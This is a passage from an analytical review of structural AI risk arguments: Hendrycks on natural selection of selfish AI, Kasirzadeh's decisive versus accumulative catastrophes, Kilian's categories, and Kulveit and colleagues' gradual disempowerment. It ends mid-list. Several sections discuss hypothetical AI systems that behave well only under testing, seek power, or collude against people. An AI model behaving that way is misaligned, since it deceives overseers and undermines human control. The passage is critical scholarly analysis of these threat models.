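Selection has also produced vampire bats that feed hungry neighbours and worker ants that never breed, so Hendrycks considered whether it might make AI systems kind. He thought the usual causes of kindness would not make them kind to people. Animals help those who can return the favour, but people would have little to offer a far more capable system. Animals also help relatives. By Hamilton's rule, selection favours this when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is relatedness, *b* the benefit to the relative and *c* the cost to the helper. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but this does not affect his conclusion.) AI systems have much more information in common with each other than with people, so they would tend to favour their own kind.

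Hendrycks's picture differs from Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that turns everything into paperclips. Hendrycks thought a system with such a senseless obsession would do badly among competitors that did not share it.

### Developers as breeders

One objection is that developers decide which systems survive, much as breeders decide which dogs have puppies, and breeders have made dogs far tamer than wolves. The objection has some merit for now. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes training, where developers set the objective, as the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems. It adds that developers and users could exert more pressure in future by discarding or replacing agents after release.

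Hendrycks replied to the objection in an appendix, arguing that breeders can remove only the traits they can see, and that a capable agent may behave well during a test, as Volkswagen's cars did during emissions tests. A developer who breeds out selfishness may also produce a less competitive system while others sell selfish ones. Once people depend on a system, it may be too late to withdraw it.

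In the invented example, if testers find and delete a fraction *d* of the weakly constrained agents in each generation, those agents leave 1.2(1 − *d*) copies for every copy the other agents leave. They stop spreading once *d* reaches one sixth, so testers can stop the spread without catching every such agent. But if only half of the developers run tests, and agents move freely between companies, those developers must catch a third of the weakly constrained agents they handle. Developers who handle less than a sixth of all agents cannot stop the spread even with perfect tests. On these assumptions, the risk is structural because a single careful company with a small market share would barely change the outcome, but a law requiring every developer to test could remove it.

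In his last reply, Hendrycks went further and suggested that nearly all industrial AI development could be interpreted as natural selection, because developers mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive. This makes the theory very hard to refute, because it then covers good outcomes as well as bad ones. Aircraft makers, for example, also meet Lewontin's conditions, since they vary their designs, build on earlier ones and sell more of whatever airlines prefer. Yet American fatalities in commercial aviation, which Hendrycks himself praises, fell by 95% in twenty years under a regulator that approves designs before use.

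He concluded that only the intensity of selection is in doubt, "rather than whether catastrophic risk factors will emerge at all". That does not follow, because the conditions guarantee that some variants will spread, but these need not be the harmful ones. Which variants spread depends on what buyers, regulators and courts reward, and on whether they can see the harm.

To argue that selection favours selfish AI systems, Hendrycks relies partly on the history of AI. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but they cannot read a modern language model in the same way. Hendrycks counts it as selfish behaviour when an AI system helps people build less interpretable ones, because this reduces human control, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) does the same when it restates his argument. Developers certainly traded transparency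 for performance, but this is weak evidence that selection will produce systems that deceive their owners and seek power.

His remedies included more safety research, withholding legal rights from AI systems for several decades, and international cooperation to remove competitive pressure. He also hoped that cooperative AI systems could band together against selfish ones, forming what he called a Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes. The Leviathan would fail if one system became stronger than all the others combined, or if the systems colluded against people.

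Hendrycks adds a specific control loop, differential copying, to Critch's idea of a robust agent-agnostic process. The distinct prediction is that selection changes the mix of agents, as some kinds multiply and others disappear. Researchers could look for this change by recording which models people copy, adapt and retire. The two ideas also cover different cases, since Critch's flash war, for example, involves no copying.

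### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

A harmful trait can spread for years without causing a disaster. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) asked how slow damage of many kinds could end in an existential catastrophe. The paper was published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025.

She contrasted two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, superintelligent AI could cause one through an abrupt, large-scale event. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She found the decisive view in the work of the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history".

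Kasirzadeh also wanted to connect researchers who worried about superintelligence with those who studied bias, surveillance and misinformation. The first group usually treated these harms as a separate and lesser subject. In a 2023 interview Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to warn about AI, said that the concerns of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru were not "existentially serious". If the accumulative hypothesis is right, such harms could be early stages of an existential catastrophe.

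She traced each hypothesis through the stages that systems analysts use, from a first disturbance to the point where a whole system changes state:

| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Where the disruption starts | One misaligned superintelligence | Many AI systems, each with local effects |
| How it spreads | Rapidly, through every important part of society | Through particular groups of institutions, which then affect each other |
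| Why nobody stops it | Each success makes the system more powerful | Each disruption leaves society less able to correct the next |

Her main example, the "perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Unstable markets crash and people riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

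None of the earlier problems would have destroyed civilisation on its own. But several of them involve criminals, terrorists or repressive governments, so accumulative risk is not the same as structural risk. A series of unrelated attacks and accidents could gradually weaken a society even if competition caused none of them.

Kasirzadeh considered the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replied that the modern world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become a global one. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads, but not that it would be permanent, since most economies recovered. Another objection was that nobody could track so many interacting causes. She thought this complexity was a reason to build better monitoring and to simulate the process, but she did not say where the critical thresholds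 lie.

### Slow erosion followed by a shock

The two hypotheses overlap when a long decline ends in a sudden disaster. In Part II of Christiano's story, for example, influence-seeking systems exploit a shock to a society that has come to depend on them. If one of those systems is superintelligent, the final event is abrupt and comes from a superintelligence, as in the decisive hypothesis, but it succeeds only because of the earlier decline, as in the accumulative hypothesis.

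A simple hypothetical model can separate the two contributions. Suppose a society with resilience *R* faces one shock each year and collapses if the shock is larger than *R*. If shock sizes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10, the chance of collapse in a given year is e^(−*R*/10).

| Resilience | Yearly chance of collapse |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005% |
| 60 | 0.25% |
| 40 | 1.8% |
| 20 | 13.5% |

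The shocks are no worse in the last row than in the first, so erosion accounts for the whole increase. A shock of 150 would destroy any of these societies, so it is fair to call it decisive. A shock of 30 destroys only the weakest, which is the accumulative case. But if a shock of 50 hits a society whose resilience has fallen from 100 to 40, preventing either the shock or the decline would have saved it, and neither label is more correct. It is more useful to ask whether a healthy society would have survived the shock, and whether an ordinary shock would have destroyed the weakened one.

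In this model, halving the average shock has the same effect as doubling resilience. Either would reduce the 13.5% in the last row to 1.8%. If very large shocks are more common than the exponential curve predicts, resilience helps less.

The model supports Kasirzadeh's view that the two kinds of risk need different forms of governance, used together. For decisive risks, she recommended central control over the development of advanced AI, with international monitoring like that for nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she wanted many bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do to track risks to the whole banking system.

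Both the model and the accumulative hypothesis mostly assume the erosion without explaining it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) proposes one cause. It compares three technological disasters and argues that an organisation can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure, without negligence or malice. Kasirzadeh's monitors might miss this kind of drift because the records would show that everyone had followed the rules.

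An accumulative catastrophe is almost the opposite of a RAAP. Critch's production web absorbs disturbances and keeps going, whereas the society in Kasirzadeh's scenario becomes less and less able to absorb them. What happens to that society also depends on which shock arrives and when, so a decade without a severe one might give people time to recover. Kasirzadeh also outlines a mechanism in which damage that reduces a society's capacity for repair makes further damage more likely. Dafoe had already made part of this point in 2020 with his idea of risk factors. Nobody can yet test the mechanism because it lacks rates and thresholds, and the division into decisive and accumulative risks is mainly a classification.

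### Kilian's categories and proposed simulation

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, began with the two loose groupings of structural risk that Clarke had suggested in 2022, and added feedback loops as a third:

- **Antecedent structural causes.** Existing incentives or customs lead people to use AI dangerously. A company releases an untested model to keep up with a rival, or developers who believe in open source publish a model whose safeguards anyone can remove.
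- **Antecedent AI system causes.** A new AI capability changes the conditions under which people act. One of Kilian's examples is social media algorithms that may polarise voters.
- **Deleterious feedback loops.** Each side's response gives the other a reason to go further. China removed barriers between civilian and military research, and the United States restricted its access to advanced chips. The restrictions encouraged a black market and sped up China's own chip industry.

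These categories overlap. Kilian writes that all structural risks involve feedback loops, so the third category does not exclude any of them, and he admits that deciding which cause came first is a chicken-and-egg problem. He also puts the use of AI to design a bioweapon in the second category, although most people would call that misuse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, defines structural risk more narrowly. It excludes harms that a change in one person's behaviour would have prevented, so the bioweapon example would not normally count.

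Kilian traces the loops to trust, power and incentives, at levels from individuals to states and the whole world. For example, disinformation lowers public trust, governments respond with AI-generated messages of their own, and trust falls again. Each step is a testable causal claim, but he does not estimate how strong any of the effects are.

To study them, he proposes an index and then a simulation. The index would measure how fast AI is spreading, how far businesses and armed forces have adopted it, whether policy is improving, and how much people and organisations depend on it. Analysts would put every measure on a common scale, such as 1 to 100, and could then calculate a total for a country or the world. Some scores would rely on expert judgement, and a burst of new legislation could mask growing dependence in a single total.

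The index would then supply starting values for an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which individuals, companies and states each follow simple rules. Researchers would run it hundreds or thousands of times under different policies and look for unexpected patterns. Kilian warns that too many agents would make the model useless, and wants it only to approximate the main interactions. Pilditch (2024), whom Kilian cites, had also argued in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* for studying the chain of events that makes people dependent on an AI system, as well as the failure at the end of it.

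Kilian's paper offers a classification and a research plan. Unlike Critch's concept, his categories describe where AI enters a chain of causes, and they apply whether or not the outcome depends on who takes part. Kilian did not run the simulations he proposed, but they could test Critch's claim. A researcher could program simulated companies to cut their safety tests whenever a rival is ahead, then rerun the model with some of them replaced by more cautious companies. If testing still collapses in nearly every run, the process is robust and agent-agnostic within the model, but if a few cautious companies change the result, it is not. The result would depend heavily on the model's rules, which someone would first have to check against how real companies behave.

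## Gradual disempowerment: why institutions serve people and how AI could change that

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extended the reasoning behind Scott Alexander's coffee plantation, whose owner stops caring about workers he no longer needs, to the whole economy, to culture and to states. Jan Kulveit and Raymond Douglas wrote the paper, which came out in January, with Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Duvenaud and David Krueger. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over these systems as AI replaces the human participation they depended on. Kulveit and colleagues made six claims:

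1. Large institutions such as markets and governments serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Two things keep them doing so: deliberate human action, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the institutions' reliance on human labour and thinking.
3. If institutions rely less on people, both of these weaken, and institutions may drift away from what people want.
4. Some institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
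5. The economy, culture and states influence one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people lose the ability to command resources or influence events, which would be an existential catastrophe.

All of this could happen even if each AI system did exactly what its user asked, no system sought power, and there was no sudden jump in capability.

### Explicit control and implicit alignment

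Kulveit and colleagues call an institution aligned to the degree that it satisfies what people want, which is not the same as being just. Some of this alignment is explicit, as when people vote, strike, boycott companies, give to charity or turn down jobs in industries they dislike. The rest is implicit. An institution serves people because it needs their labour and thinking, whether or not anyone is trying to influence it. For example, someone who buys a coffee relies on farmers, agricultural scientists, drivers and baristas, most of whom work for their own benefit, and she can pay them because somebody pays for her work too.

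The explicit methods often depend on the implicit ones. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott works only if the boycotters have money to spend. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect the explicit and implicit methods to weaken together.

Governments have needed people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need pushed states to become more inclusive. A government that wants skilled workers and motivated soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues mention South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later. Even a totalitarian government needs people to run its police, and those people can refuse orders.

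The paper applies evolutionary theory to culture, treating ideas, customs and works of art as variants that compete to spread. Until now they could spread only through people. Recipes, money and ways of settling disputes spread partly because they helped the communities that adopted them. Harmful ideas spread too, but an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them.

Many institutions have needed people's labour and still treated them terribly. Slave plantations depended on human labour for almost everything, and slavery in the Americas lasted more than three centuries. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states have seized property, revoked rights and driven people to genocide. They argue that such systems still relied on people, which left people some influence and eventually brought the systems down if they failed to support basic needs. That is a much weaker claim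 than the one about coffee, because a plantation owner only needed his slaves alive and able to work, and he used violence to make them work.

An institution's reliance on people seems to protect them mainly when they can withhold what it needs. That reliance can also give the institution a reason to control them. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite on public education, argued that governments often expanded schooling after civil wars to teach obedience.

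Institutions also serve people whose labour they don't need. Retired people do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and healthcare. One reason is that retired people vote. Another is that workers have retired parents and expect to retire themselves. If almost nobody worked, the second reason would disappear and such spending would depend more on people's votes.

Kulveit and colleagues think implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it absent. This also makes it hard to test. Historians can compare states that needed their citizens to different degrees, but they have no case of a state that did not need its citizens at all.

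### The figures for the United States

Two statistics support the view that the economy is run by and for people. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US GDP at around 60%, stable for over a century, and consumer spending's share at around 70%.

The first figure now looks a little high. The paper cites *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices*, a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database. In that series, labour's share was 62.8% in 1950, peaked at 64.9% in 1970 and had fallen to its lowest value, 56.8%, by 2023. The series starts in 1950, so it cannot by itself show a century of stability, but Kulveit and colleagues also cite the economist Nicholas Kaldor, who in 1961 listed a steady labour share among the regularities of economic growth.

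More recent data also show the labour share falling. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives a preliminary labour share of 53.0% for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. This figure covers only nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76% of GDP, so it isn't directly comparable with the paper's 60%. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector*, an index of the same measure, is about 6% below its 2017 average.

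AI cannot explain most of this decline in labour's share of GDP. The share fell from 64.0% in 2001 to 58.6% in 2010, long before companies used language models, and then stayed near 59% until 2019. The data show that labour's share can fall for years without people losing control of the economy.

The figure for consumer spending is better supported. The *Gross Domestic Product* page from Ball State University's Center for Business and Economic Research lists $21.4 trillion of consumer spending and $31.4 trillion of GDP for the last quarter of 2025, or about 68%. The share has varied widely over time. FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product* shows 81.8% in 1932 and 62.7% in 1941, and the share fell below 54% in 1942. During the war the government needed workers more than ever but directed much of what they made away from households.

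Consumer spending is also well above labour's share of income. People already fund part of their spending from profits, rents, pensions and government transfers, so consumption depends less on work than the coffee example suggests.

### Why employers might stop needing people

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic, and people moved to work that the machines could not do. A calculator still needed someone to decide what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could take over both the task and the decisions about it. They draw on *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017), which studied "worker-replacing" technology, where machine labour can perfectly substitute for human labour. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledged that some of their colleagues see AI as only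 the latest wave of automation, and every earlier wave left large areas of work to people. If AI does the same, people in those areas could become more valuable, and claim 3 would be much weaker.

Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures to replace people with AI. The first is competition. As in Critch's production web, companies that wait for human approval fall behind. The second is scale. Each human expert takes years to train, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power and run it day and night. Investors will therefore prefer businesses that depend on AI.

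Regulation adds to this, because employers must meet minimum wage and safety standards and pay social security contributions. Kulveit and colleagues found few equivalent costs for AI, and they expect legislators to move more slowly than the technology. Finally, people and companies may stop investing in human skills before AI can do the work, which the paper calls anticipatory disinvestment. A student who expects AI to read X-rays in ten years has less reason to train as a radiologist, and a hospital has less reason to train her. This leaves fewer good radiologists, which strengthens the case for using AI.

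Some of these pressures are easier to resist than others. Governments could close the regulatory gap by taxing AI labour as they tax wages, though a country that did this alone might lose business. Disinvestment can correct itself if AI performs worse than expected, because a shortage of radiologists raises their pay. The strength of the competitive pressure depends on how much human oversight costs a company, which Critch and Christiano argued about without a measurement.

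Korinek and Stiglitz mention another effect that works in people's favour. As wages become a smaller share of costs, inventors gain less from saving labour and more from saving other inputs, so the incentive to automate should weaken. They do not rely on this effect, because even close to full automation the remaining wages may be large enough to make the last steps worthwhile.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

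Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, and may even get richer, but lose their share of influence. The economy grows quickly and looks healthy by the usual measures, while more and more of its activity serves AI operations, such as building vast computing facilities for purposes no human has. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich.

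Workers can earn more even as their share of the economy's income shrinks. Suppose output rises from 100 to 1,000 while the share paid in wages falls from 60% to 10%. Wages then rise from 60 to 100, so workers earn two thirds more than before, but all other income rises from 40 to 900. Whatever happens to prices, this is relative disempowerment, because workers receive, and can direct, a much smaller share of the economy's income.

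Whether workers are also worse off depends on the prices of the things they buy, compared with the average price of everything the economy makes. If those prices rise by more than two thirds, wages of 100 buy less than wages of 60 used to. Even then the workers are not absolutely disempowered. If basic needs cost 30 at the old prices, wages still cover them until prices reach about 3.3 times their old level.

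Average prices can hide large differences between goods. Suppose workers spend 40% of their money on housing, food and energy, and AI halves the price of everything else. If the price of those essentials triples, workers' usual purchases cost 1.5 times as much in total, and if it quadruples, they cost 1.9 times as much. Workers whose wages had risen by a factor between 1.5 and 1.9 would be better off in the first case and poorer in the second. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a similar situation, in which entertaining virtual worlds and mood-altering drugs are cheap but land and energy are not.

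#### Wages in Korinek and Stiglitz's model

In the model, output depends on capital *K* and on the sum of human labour *H* and machine labour *M*:

*Y* = *F*(*K*, *H* + *M*).

Doubling all the inputs doubles output, and the wage *w* equals what one more unit of labour would add. If machine labour increases while capital stays the same, there is less capital for each worker, so the wage falls. The return on capital, *r*, rises by just enough that its owners gain what existing labour loses:

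(*H* + *M*) d*w*/d*M* + *K* d*r*/d*M* = 0.

This happens only in the short run. Higher returns encourage investment, and if capital eventually grows in proportion to labour, the wage goes back to where it was, even as the human share of output falls towards zero. Korinek and Stiglitz thought this would not be too bad for workers, provided that workers care about their absolute income rather than their relative income.

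The following numbers are invented, and assume that *Y* = *K*^0.4 (*H* + *M*)^0.6 with 100 units of human labour throughout.

| Capital | Machine labour | Output | Human wages | Human wage share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 100 | 500 | 293 | 29 | 10% |
| 600 | 500 | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| 2,150 | 500 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The last row is the earlier case, in which wages reach 100. In this model, that happens only if capital grows much faster than labour. The wage share is 10% in all three automated economies, but workers' income falls by half in one and rises by two thirds in another, so the wage share alone is a poor guide to whether people are suffering.

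Korinek and Stiglitz found that workers fare worse if production needs a resource in fixed supply, such as land. The resource eventually limits growth, real wages fall, and its owners take the gains. Workers can lose out even if land matters only for housing, because rich people buy the homes in the city centre and workers move to the edge, where they spend more of the day commuting. In a more speculative part of the paper, they considered superintelligent machines that command a growing share of scarce resources and push ordinary people below subsistence. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by absolute disempowerment in the economy.

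### Capital ownership and redistribution

If people own the 900 that no longer goes to workers in the invented case, humanity as a whole may have lost nothing, and the problem is the familiar one of inequality. A government could tax that income and give some of it to people without shares. To restore the workers' old 60% of all income, it would have to give them 500 of the 900.

Korinek and Stiglitz were fairly optimistic that a government could do this. Taxing land doesn't reduce the supply of land, so a state can tax landowners' extra income and pay it to workers without shrinking the economy. It can also tax windfall gains on old investments, if it can distinguish those investments from new ones. They showed that everyone could be better off, but they left politics out of their analysis and so didn't show that any government would pass such a law.

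Kulveit and colleagues accept that capital ownership, redistribution or a universal basic income might keep people prosperous, but doubt that these would keep people in charge. Owners may have to leave decisions to AI systems that act too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to check, and some systems might effectively own themselves, like the companies in Alexander's *Ascended Economy?*. They cite Beren Millidge, who argued in 2025 that owning capital does not preserve power when technology changes quickly. The English landed aristocracy, for example, began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

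The aristocrats in this example lost out to other people, which makes it less worrying. It shows that current owners might be replaced, but human owners as a group would lose out only if AI systems came to hold or direct the wealth themselves. AI systems currently have no legal right to own property, but they could still direct it if their owners approve whatever they propose. The argument therefore depends on how well owners can supervise them.

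A handful of people could also come to own nearly everything, an outcome between inequality and the loss of human control. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) discusses a version of this as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome, in which AI with human-level abilities concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Humans would still be in charge, but most people would have lost their influence, just as they would if machines had taken it.

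### Culture that spreads through machines

Culture might come to depend less on people because AI can offer things that most people would welcome. A company can offer an AI companion that seems to have unlimited patience and affection, which few people find in their friends. It can also offer tutors, therapists and stories made for one reader, at a price that no human could match. Society will be slow to learn the risks, as it was with spam and social media addiction. Once enough conversation and entertainment pass through AI, people who refuse to use it will miss out, much as people who refuse to hire a lawyer do badly in court.

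If AI systems also create and pass on ideas among themselves, ideas that are easy for machines to reproduce will have an advantage. The paper's example is Sydney, the volatile and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later models. One of those models, Llama 3.1 405B, would adopt a similar character after a few lines of prompting, even though a different company made it.

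Sydney is weak evidence that culture can do without people. It became famous because human readers found it fascinating, and it became rare because companies adjusted their models to suppress it. Kulveit and colleagues say that it did little harm. As long as people choose what to read and watch, culture has to appeal to them, but this protects them less than it may seem to, because many things appeal to people without doing them any good.

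Kulveit and colleagues illustrate relative disempowerment in culture with the example of Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools let Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and reach a wider audience than before, and distant tribes are more closely connected. Yet their cultures have little influence on the countries around them. Human culture could flourish in the same way while AI produced most of what people see and hear. Absolute disempowerment would mean that people no longer understood the culture around them or gained anything from it. Ideologies could also become more dangerous, because one that killed off its human followers might survive among machines. This last danger arises only if the economy can keep those machines running without people.

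### Stronger pursuit of harmful incentives

Claim 4 does not depend on institutions needing people less. Websites already test which version of a page holds attention longest, and recommendation algorithms have made online content more addictive. AI could search for people's weaknesses much more thoroughly, and political movements could use it to find the conspiracy theories that spread best. A harmful business has to find people willing to work for it, and some will refuse, demand more money or talk to a journalist. Competent AI workers would remove this difficulty.

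Developers could train those AI workers to refuse harmful work, and if they all did, a harmful business might find it harder to hire than it does today. Regulators and investigators can use AI as well. Claim 4 is also in tension with claim 1. If institutions mostly reward what people want, then AI that pursues those rewards more effectively should mostly make things better.

Christiano's argument about proxies such as profit could reconcile the two claims. Supporting claim 4 would then require, beyond a list of existing abuses, some reason to expect that incentives which work tolerably now would fail under stronger optimisation, and that people would be too slow to change them.

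### States without taxpayers or soldiers

Governments have their own reasons to use AI. A country that relies on human soldiers and planners may fall behind rivals that use AI. AI officials would cost less than human ones, work at all hours and apply rules more consistently. If the government could control them, they would also be unlikely to take bribes, build up their own following or refuse an order for reasons of conscience. Citizens might well be grateful for officials who don't take bribes, though a ruler could want AI officials because they obey.

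Kulveit and colleagues examine three things that tie a state to its citizens: tax, force and law. If AI produces most of the economy's output, the state will collect most of its revenue from AI profits and have less to gain from educating people or helping them to be productive. A government also has to keep its soldiers and police reasonably loyal, and it cannot do too much harm to the population they come from. In August 1991, Soviet units refused to storm the Russian parliament, and a coup collapsed within days. Automated forces would presumably have followed the order, and better surveillance might have dispersed the crowd before it formed. Human officials interpret the law with some discretion, and citizens can at least try to understand it. If AI drafted and applied the law, officials would find it harder to use discretion and citizens would find the law harder to understand.

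Under relative disempowerment, such a state might look excellent, with low crime, working services and elections held on schedule. But ministers ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, and an oversight board has to use another AI system to check the answers. Protest achieves little because the state can predict it and does not need the protesters. Under absolute disempowerment, the state pursues its own survival and treats people as a nuisance or a threat.

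Elections give politicians a reason to serve voters who pay no tax, as they do with many pensioners. Kulveit and colleagues do not deny this, but they argue that a government that no longer needed its citizens' taxes would lose less by taking away their rights. Its leaders would still have to want to do so and be able to get away with it. Replacing human soldiers and police with AI is therefore more alarming than replacing human taxpayers. A government that depends on AI for its revenue can still be voted out, but if it refuses to leave and its forces obey every order, citizens can do very little about it.

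### The comparison with oil states

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from outside sources, such as oil revenue, rather than from taxing its people. Kulveit and colleagues cite Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani's 1987 book on Arab rentier states as evidence that governments become less responsive when they depend less on their citizens. Such a government can do without its citizens' taxes and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

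*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, April 2025), a series of essays, centres on this comparison. Its title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse by their ordinary citizens than countries with more varied economies. The series opens with the claim that automating all work would remove the need for regular people in the economy. In a separate post setting out the argument, Drago wrote that governments and companies living on "intelligence on tap" would get no return on investing in people, such as educating them for jobs. He expected the incentives to resemble those of a rentier state, with much more at stake.

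Political scientists disagree more about oil's effect on democracy than the comparison suggests. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Ross proposed that their governments tax lightly and spend generously to avoid demands for a say in government, that they can afford more repression, and that oil wealth does not move people into the kinds of education and work that usually precede democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that countries with oil may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil. They followed individual countries over much longer periods, some from the nineteenth century, and found no sign that growing reliance on natural resources made them more authoritarian.

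Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to hold back democracy only in the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took over revenue that had gone to foreign companies. If they are right, AI's effect on democracy could depend greatly on who collects the profits. A government that owns the AI systems would resemble an oil state. One that has to tax private companies would depend on those companies, and one whose citizens use AI made abroad might collect very little.

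Much of this research examines why autocracies with oil stay autocratic, not whether an established democracy would decay. Norway was a democracy long before companies found oil in its part of the North Sea in 1969, and it has remained one. Venezuela was an oil-rich democracy for about four decades before its institutions broke down. Neither case fully tests what Kulveit and colleagues fear, because Norwegians still work and pay high taxes, and Venezuela's government still needed human soldiers. AI could replace a state's police as well as its taxpayers, which oil cannot do, so an AI-funded state could become more independent of its people than any oil state has been.

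The small Gulf monarchies offer a closer parallel. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most private-sector work, and citizens are a small minority of the population. Citizens have little political power but receive well-paid public jobs and generous benefits. This looks a lot like relative disempowerment, and it suggests that people can live comfortably under a government that hardly needs their labour. It also counts against the idea of implicit alignment, because the foreign workers, whose labour these states depend on, have far fewer rights and benefits than citizens. The rulers have other reasons to keep citizens content, such as family and tribal ties and the fear of revolt. An automated security force would remove the fear of revolt, and nobody knows how long the family and tribal ties would last without it.

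## Gradual disempowerment: whether the loss would spread and become permanent

The fifth claim Kulveit and colleagues make is that a decline in one institution makes the others worse. A healthy institution can sometimes restrain a failing one, since governments regulate markets and public opinion influences governments. A government that no longer needed its citizens might therefore still treat them well if companies needed their labour, or if most people firmly believed in their rights. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would protect people from the effects of AI. Their sixth claim is that people would eventually and permanently lose the ability to influence events.

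### How decline could spread from one institution to another

The links between institutions work as well for bad purposes as for good ones. Lobbying and advertising can promote clean water or cigarettes, and the tobacco industry spent decades using its wealth to influence lawmakers and public attitudes.

Fixing the problem in one part of society can also shift it to another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the state taxes AI profits to give everyone an income. People can pay for food again, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. If the state protects them from manipulative AI content, it gains control over what they see and hear. Giving voters more direct power over the state would reduce that danger, but any harmful idea that spread among voters would then have more effect on policy.

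*Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (Kulveit, 2025) compares the usual discussion of these problems to a shell game. When Kulveit explained how workers might lose economic power, people told him that the state would redistribute wealth. When he explained how states might stop listening to citizens, they told him that culture and democratic institutions would prevent it. When he described how culture might drift, they pointed to the economy or the government. He thought each answer was reasonable alone, but each relies on some institution that still needs people. Kulveit and colleagues expect the economy, the state and culture all to need people less, because companies, governments and individuals each have their own reasons to use AI.

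#### From company profits to weaker regulation

The paper describes the parts of one such loop in several places. Together they make this sequence:

1. A company replaces employees with AI. Its profits rise, and less of its income goes to wages.
2. It spends some of the profit on lobbying, campaign donations and advertising. It may also buy media outlets. Companies with heavy investments in AI already own most of the largest social media sites.
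3. Voters grow more comfortable with automation, and legislators weaken rules that would have required human approval of important decisions. The legislators also want economic growth, and they fear falling behind other countries.
4. With fewer rules, companies can replace more people, and profits rise again.
5. The opposition meanwhile gets weaker. Strikes lose their force, and households that have lost wages have less money for campaigns of their own.

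The loss of human influence could spread without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI companies already have a financial reason to oppose some regulation, but they don't estimate how much lobbying weakens the rules or how much weaker rules would raise profits.

The decline of smoking shows that people can break a loop of this kind, even if it takes decades. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, and fewer than 12% did in 2022, after doctors, courts and legislators had turned against the industry. Most of those doctors and judges did not get their income or information from tobacco companies. If their successors get both from AI companies, they will find it harder to turn against the AI industry.

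#### How strong the links would have to be

A toy calculation separates claim 5 from claim 6. Let *x* measure how much worse each of the three institutions serves people than it does today, and suppose that AI directly worsens each of them by *s*. If every unit of decline in one institution adds *a* units to each of the other two, they settle where *x* = *s* + 2*ax*, which gives

*x* = *s*/(1 − 2*a*).

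| Strength of each link (*a*) | Final decline (*x*) |
|---|---|
| 0 | *s* |
| 0.1 | 1.25*s* |
| 0.25 | 2*s* |
| 0.4 | 5*s* |
| 0.5 or more | no limit |

With links of 0.1 to 0.4, claim 5 is true and claim 6 is false. The institutions make each other worse, but only up to a limit, and *x* would fall back to zero if people removed the original cause. If *a* is greater than 0.5, each institution's decline keeps the others declining even after the original cause is gone.

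People also push back. If they correct *b* units for every unit of decline, the loop runs away only once 2*a* − *b* reaches 1. Links of 0.5 would do limited damage as long as *b* stayed well above zero. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether people lose their ability to correct the decline as institutions get worse. Nobody has measured *a* or *b*.

### Proposed measures and remedies

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track how much influence people still have. They suggest these indicators:

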